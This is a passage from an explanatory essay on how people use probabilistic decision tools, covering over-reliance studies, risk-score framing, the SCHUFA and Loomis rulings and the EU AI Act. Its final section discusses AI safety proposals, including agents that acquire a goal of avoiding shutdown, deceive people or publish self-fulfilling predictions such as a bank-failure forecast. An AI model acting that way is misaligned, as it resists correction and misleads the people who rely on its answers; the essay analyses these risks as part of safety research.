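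Recommendations are harder to evaluate than labels because they include a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Cao and colleagues told participants that 20% of the moles were cancers, yet participants initially called 59% of them cancer, and 91% of their mistakes were false alarms. Their accuracy was poor, but if missing a cancer is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, calling a mole cancer is the better choice whenever the risk is above 20%. A participant who rejects a "benign" label for this reason may understand the tool well. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants to estimate the probability of cancer as well as make a decision.

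### Criminal risk as a category, a percentage or a frequency

The wording of a risk can change decisions about a person's liberty even when the number is the same. In a 2000 study, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to decide whether to discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% of the clinicians refused. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit such an act, 41% refused.

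According to the researchers, "20 out of 100" makes people picture the violent individuals, while "20%" remains abstract. This complicates the common advice to use frequencies, which make it easier to work out what a positive medical test means because people can count cases instead of multiplying percentages. The clinicians, however, were given the risk and only had to decide whether it was acceptable, and the frequency made it feel larger.

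Percentages can also mislead, depending on which outcome they describe. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John (2011) found in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* that people generally chose to confine someone with a 26% probability of violence but to release someone with a 74% probability of no violence. Courts that print a defendant's chance of staying arrest-free may therefore release more people without changing any of the scores. A court could print both figures, since neither wording is neutral on its own.

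Categories tend to affect people more than numbers do. In *Same Score, Different Message* (2014), Jorge Varela and colleagues gave people who had reported for jury duty a description of a sexual offender with a high or low score on a risk tool. The score made the most difference to how dangerous he seemed when it was given as a category. A category may help readers who would otherwise ignore a number, but it may also mislead them, since "high risk" can describe a group in which most people are not arrested again.

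Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people without legal training use numerical risk scores. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those who saw the tool's score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the tool alone. They also couldn't judge their own accuracy or the tool's. The scores led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

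*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 people made decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to increases in risk when they decided whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. So a score can affect how much weight people give to risk as well as how high they think the risk is. A court that wants judges to balance safety against liberty could get more accurate predictions and still get decisions it considers worse.

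### Why do people follow wrong outputs?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for over-reliance, and the experiments support them to different degrees.

Anchoring is a bias in which the first answer a person considers tends to pull their final answer towards it. The anchor can be the tool's answer or the person's own, depending on which comes first. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 people, each extra point of confidence in one's own answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. But this is weak evidence of a bias, because anyone who is surer of an answer should need a better reason to give it up.

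Changing when people see the tool's suggestion is a better test of anchoring. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which delaying the suggestion, or otherwise slowing people down, reduced over-reliance. We would expect this if people anchor on the suggestion, but the extra time to think could also explain it. Asking people for an initial answer can also cause under-reliance. Cohen and colleagues told participants that their tool had been right about 76% of the time, yet participants who first gave their own answers were right only 50% of the time after seeing the tool's.

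Another explanation is base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Everyone used two versions of a tool, one trained on a balanced set of cases and one trained on too many cases of dengue. People were worse at judging when to rely on the unbalanced version, and the researchers found that its bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other. If a tool suggests dengue often enough, users may come to think dengue is common and find the next suggestion of it more plausible. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their study plan, so its results need confirmation.

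People may also follow tools to save effort. In the medical experiment, people without the tool used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the tool's plain answers. Although people with the tool searched less, they took longer, about 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.6. First-person hedges raised the share of answers that used people's own searches from 23% to 34%, so a warning can restore some of this checking.

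The lack of independent information explains much of the difference between the experiments. Suppose a tool's answer has a probability p of being right and there are k options. If a person who knows nothing else rejects it and picks one of the others at random, her chance of being right is

(1 − p) / (k − 1).

This is smaller than p unless p is below 1/k. With five options and a tool that gives its answer a 40% probability, rejecting that answer and guessing among the other four gives her a 15% chance of being right. Knowing that the tool's answer is uncertain doesn't help her unless she can also work out the right one. On a yes-or-no question, she only needs to recognise that the tool's answer is wrong. This difference may be one reason hedges helped with the medical questions while probabilities did not help with the LSAT.

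But people also follow wrong outputs when they do have independent information. In the skin experiment, the network classified one cancer as benign with 94% confidence, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer on their own. It also classified a benign mole as cancer, although 74% of participants had judged it correctly. On both images, participants became less accurate after they saw the network's answer. On the third image that the network got wrong, 88% of participants had also been wrong, so they were unlikely to correct it.

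### Can volunteers stand in for professionals?

Most of these participants were online volunteers, paid workers on crowdsourcing sites or students. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most lay people couldn't answer, and Cao and colleagues excluded anyone with training in diagnosing skin cancer. Such participants are suitable for studying tools aimed at the public, such as search engines and symptom checkers. But judges and doctors have knowledge that these participants lack, and could use it to correct a tool.

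Research on how professionals differ is mixed. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues cite studies in which experts gave algorithms too little weight and lost accuracy, while novices relied on them too much. A warning that helps volunteers by making them more sceptical could therefore harm professionals who are already too sceptical. In their own experiment, participants who knew more about plants and animals were less confident when they saw probabilities, so the same display can affect volunteers differently.

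Training protects people less against misreading numbers. The forensic clinicians responded very differently to 20% and 20 out of 100, even though assessing violence was part of their job, and physicians often misjudge what a positive test means. So findings about how people understand a format are more likely to apply to professionals than findings about how often people follow a tool.

Experiments also use tools that are wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. The tools for the logic puzzles, the medical questions and the LSAT were wrong 40% to 50% of the time. When a tool is wrong only 5% of the time, an intervention that encourages doubt can prevent far fewer errors and could lead people to reject far more correct answers.

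Finally, most of these experiments lasted a single session, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. A twenty-minute experiment can show how people first respond to a display, but not whether they will later return to their old habits, as the Texas judges did.

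## If the tool only gives a probability, who makes the decision?

A company that supplies a probability can argue that its customer makes the decision, and the customer can argue that it only followed the probability. Many Germans have faced this problem with SCHUFA, a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people and estimates how likely they are to pay their debts. Banks and landlords use its scores.

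### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU to interpret EU law.

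Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It has three conditions, and the CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court considered it broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
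- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

Producing the probability is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Such decisions are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include at least the right to have a person intervene, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

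The court also argued that the opposite reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain it, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The cost rule shows why the company that supplies the score and the company that sets the threshold both have a part in the decision. Suppose one bank earns 5% on a loan that the customer repays and loses 60% of a loan that goes bad. It should refuse applicants whose probability of default is above 5 / (5 + 60), or 7.7%. Another bank charges more and earns 12%, so its threshold is 16.7%. An applicant with a 10% probability of default gets a loan from the second bank but not from the first, so the threshold matters as much as the score. But once a bank has fixed its threshold and nobody reviews individual cases, only the score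 determines which applicants it refuses.

If a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence and often overrules it, producing the same score may not count as a decision. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend partly on how the bank uses the score. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how strongly lenders rely on scores, so German courts had to work out how an applicant could prove that reliance (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

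Two German regional courts disagreed about how to judge whether a credit score amounts to an automated decision. The regional court of Nuremberg-Fürth held in *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025) that producing a score and passing it on is not by itself an automated decision, and that a court has to examine how the recipient used the score in each case. Two months later, the regional court of Bamberg inferred from the scores' commercial use and from banks' letters that the score clearly determined decisions, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

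### What does the applicant get to know?

A second CJEU case dealt with the explanation people are owed. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

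In November 2025, the Wiesbaden administrative court applied these principles to the case of a consumer with a score of 85.96% whose loan application had failed. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA broke the law by not explaining which factors and weights produced the score.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made the right narrower but easier to use. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden had ruled in their favour. The federal court set those rulings aside because nobody had established whether the scores had harmed the four, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) explains. But applicants no longer need to know how the bank reached its decision. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, they only have to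 show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a refusal followed soon afterwards. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule and welcomes it, because for decades banks sent rejected applicants to SCHUFA and SCHUFA sent them back. It objects that people can now demand a full explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. Someone whose score contains an error would want to find the error before applying.

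A new section of Germany's data protection act, which applies from 20 November 2026, may help with this. Reuters reports that the duty to give an explanation doesn't depend on negative consequences. *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026) describes the duty as applying when a score has a decisive influence on a company's decision. These accounts are compatible, since a score can be decisive for an approval as well as a refusal. From the same date, borrowers can ask for a person to review an automated credit check.

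SCHUFA had already changed its scores in March 2026. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* reports that the new formula uses 12 criteria instead of about 250, and that consumers can add up the points themselves. The score is now a number from 0 to 999 instead of a percentage. As with the points used in American bail hearings, people can check the total but can't read a probability from it.

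### A risk score at sentencing

Under the GDPR judgment, the person affected can get protection if a score determined the outcome. By contrast, in the leading American case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a secret score because it had not determined the outcome.

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and admitted only to the lesser offences of driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, had rated him high risk. The judge mentioned this rating when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

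Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret, that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it considered his sex. The court replied that he could check the answers and records used for the score, even if he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed them. It accepted group data as one consideration among several, and found that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The sentencing judge had also given reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score. According to equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement by the company that sells COMPAS, this was why the court found that the score had not been "determinative".

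The court barred judges from using the score to determine how severe a sentence should be, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that they may use it to identify people who could avoid prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because a judge who concludes from a score that supervision in the community would be unsafe will usually choose prison.

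Reports that contain a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the ruling cited its own investigation of the tool. The warnings tell the judge that:

- the formula is a trade secret, so nobody can see how COMPAS weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
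- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had questioned whether it classifies too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool was designed for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing

Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record how they had reasoned about the score. An appeal court could then review that explanation. But a judge could still decide based on the score alone and write down good reasons afterwards.

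### Do the warnings work?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 50 past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries and asked them to estimate how likely each defendant was to reoffend and decide whether to grant bail. Since the cases were old, the researchers knew who had reoffended within two years.

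The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also didn't get better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plainer language made little difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate such predictions are.

An estimate can change without affecting the decision if it stays on the same side of the person's threshold. If someone refuses bail above 40% and a warning lowers her estimate from 60% to 50%, she still refuses. Every report also carries the same warning, whether its score is right or wrong, so the warning can make readers trust all scores less but can't help them find the wrong ones. The hedged medical answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment did improve decisions, but those participants could search the internet for the right answer, which someone reading a defendant's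 file can't do.

The participants were not judges, and they made decisions about bail, not sentencing. A judge who sees the warnings hundreds of times may respond differently, though repetition could just as easily lead the judge to skip them. *State v. Loomis*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, gives other reasons to expect the warnings to fail: they don't indicate how serious each problem is, and judges have neither the training to evaluate the tools nor much freedom to ignore them.

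### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers tools that give probabilities, whether or not a probability counts as a decision. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Its strictest duties apply to uses that it lists as high-risk, which include checking people's creditworthiness and helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The preamble says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

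The Act makes exceptions for tools that only do preparatory work or don't materially influence a decision, but a tool on the high-risk list that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A supplier of risk scores to European courts therefore couldn't avoid these duties by arguing, as SCHUFA did, that somebody else decides. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a points table like the PSA. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people, but the PSA's developers chose its points by analysing data.

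Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand and override the output. The design must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

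Knowing the tool's limits may not be enough, since the people in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment knew them and made the same decisions. Letting people override the tool helps only if they override it in the right cases, and most judges in the American studies did not. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether the person and the tool decide better together than either would alone.

People significantly affected by a decision also have a right to ask whoever used a high-risk system in making it to explain what role the system played. Unlike the right that SCHUFA's customers relied on, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a defendant could use it even if a judge had considered the score carefully.

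Courts and banks have longer than the EU first planned to prepare for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments which took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation, and ordinary search rankings are not on the high-risk list.

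### Would AI be safer if it only answered questions?

These laws deal with fairly simple scores. Some researchers have argued more broadly that much more capable AI would be safer if it gave answers and left the actions to people.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He was criticising an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI and that, in his view, had assumed such AI would act on its own. His alternative was "tool AI", and his main example was Google Maps. The argument has four steps:

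1. Software can work out which action best serves a goal without carrying it out. Google Maps finds a route but doesn't drive the car.
2. It can show its answer together with the likely consequences and some alternatives.
3. A person can examine the answer and reject it if something is wrong.
4. A mistake in the goal therefore leads to a bad suggestion, while an agent with the same mistake would act on it.

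The third step is the weakest. A driver can recognise a silly route because she knows roughly where she is going. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a plan from a far more capable system might have too many consequences for anyone to examine. The software would have to select which consequences to show, and to select well it would need information about what people care about. None of the searchers who bought the wrong car on an AI tool's advice caught the mistake, even though that advice was much easier to check than such a plan would be.

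Google Maps also gives a recommendation, so its designers have already built in a goal, such as the shortest travel time. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and his co-authors go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without recommending or pursuing anything. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

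1. Companies are building AI agents that may become more capable than people.
2. Training can give such agents goals that nobody intended, including a goal of avoiding being switched off.
3. An AI needs three things to cause a catastrophe by itself: intelligence, goals and the means to act.
4. Intelligence doesn't require goals. A system can learn how the world works without wanting anything to happen.
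5. A system without goals has no reason to deceive people, so they can use its answers safely.

The fourth premise carries most of the weight. Ordinary language models don't clearly support it, because they learn to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Bengio and his co-authors would instead train the system to treat a written statement as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to work out what best explains that. The system would also keep several theories in mind and average their predictions:

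P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks how likely a new industrial process is to cause an explosion. Given the data, theory A has a probability of 0.9 and theory B has a probability of 0.1. The risk of an explosion is 0.1% under A and 50% under B. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 0.1%, but the average weighted by the theories' probabilities is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. An engineer who accepts risks only below 1% would approve the process based on the first figure but reject it based on the second.

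The paper describes three possible uses for the system. Scientists could use it for research, developers could use it to study how to build more capable AI safely, and it could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and software would block the action if the probability was above a threshold.

### Turning answers back into actions

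The most direct objection is that a short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists the possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carries out the best one and repeats. The combined system pursues a goal even though the predictor has none. Driverless cars already act on probabilities in this way, and so would the refund program that Tom's Hardware sketched for Jev.

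A defender can reply that somebody has to write that program, so a law or a contract can forbid it. A person would also have written down the goal, so others could inspect it, whereas a goal that an agent picked up in training may be hidden. This is an advantage, but a visible goal can still be bad. Uber's engineers, for example, knew about the one-second delay before their car braked because they had designed it.

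The guardrail also acts without a person deciding each case. Whoever sets its threshold decides how much harm to risk for the sake of the agent's work, so the proposal's safety depends on that choice as well as on honest probabilities.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world, because people react to its predictions. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a well-known AI publicly gives that figure. If the AI said 98% instead, customers would rush to withdraw their money and the bank would have a 98% chance of failing. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.0196 instead of 0.0475. Training that rewarded the AI for accuracy after publication would therefore favour the prediction that makes the bank likely to fail, even though nobody gave the AI that goal.

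Bengio and his co-authors anticipate this problem. They propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world, so the system would get no reward for causing a bank run. They also consider restricting it to counterfactual questions. Asked how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer, for example, the AI would give 5%.

That answer, which predicts what would happen if nobody read the figure, removes the incentive, but it may not be what a regulator needs. If she plans to publish the figure, she wants to know what will happen after people read it. The prediction is also hard to verify, because somebody does read it. Courts have the same difficulty with detained defendants, because they can't observe what those defendants would have done if released.

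### Why people may want agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools even if the tools are safer, because customers want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. He also argued that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn faster by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run.

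Whether a person has time to make the decision depends on the task. A car that has to brake within a second can't wait for approval, but a judge who has days to prepare a sentence loses little by reading a probability and thinking about it. The need to choose experiments challenges the Scientist AI more directly, because choosing them is part of a scientist's work. A person could make those choices with the system's help, though more slowly.

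Guardrails partly address Branwen's argument, since customers could keep their agents. But a guardrail with a low threshold will block many harmless actions, and a company that uses one may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Companies therefore need more than evidence that the design is safer before they will adopt it. They also need rules that apply to their competitors, or customers willing to pay for safety.

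It has also not been shown that anyone can build such a system. The 2025 paper describes a design and a research plan, and Bengio launched a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, that year to carry it out. Some of the mathematics is further along. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and other researchers, derives upper limits on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. It does this by looking for a cautious theory that is still plausible given the data. In the explosion example, if theory B were still plausible, the guardrail would use theory B's 50% instead of the 5% average. The limits hold only under certain conditions, including that the true theory is among those the system includes. People still have to define what counts as harm.
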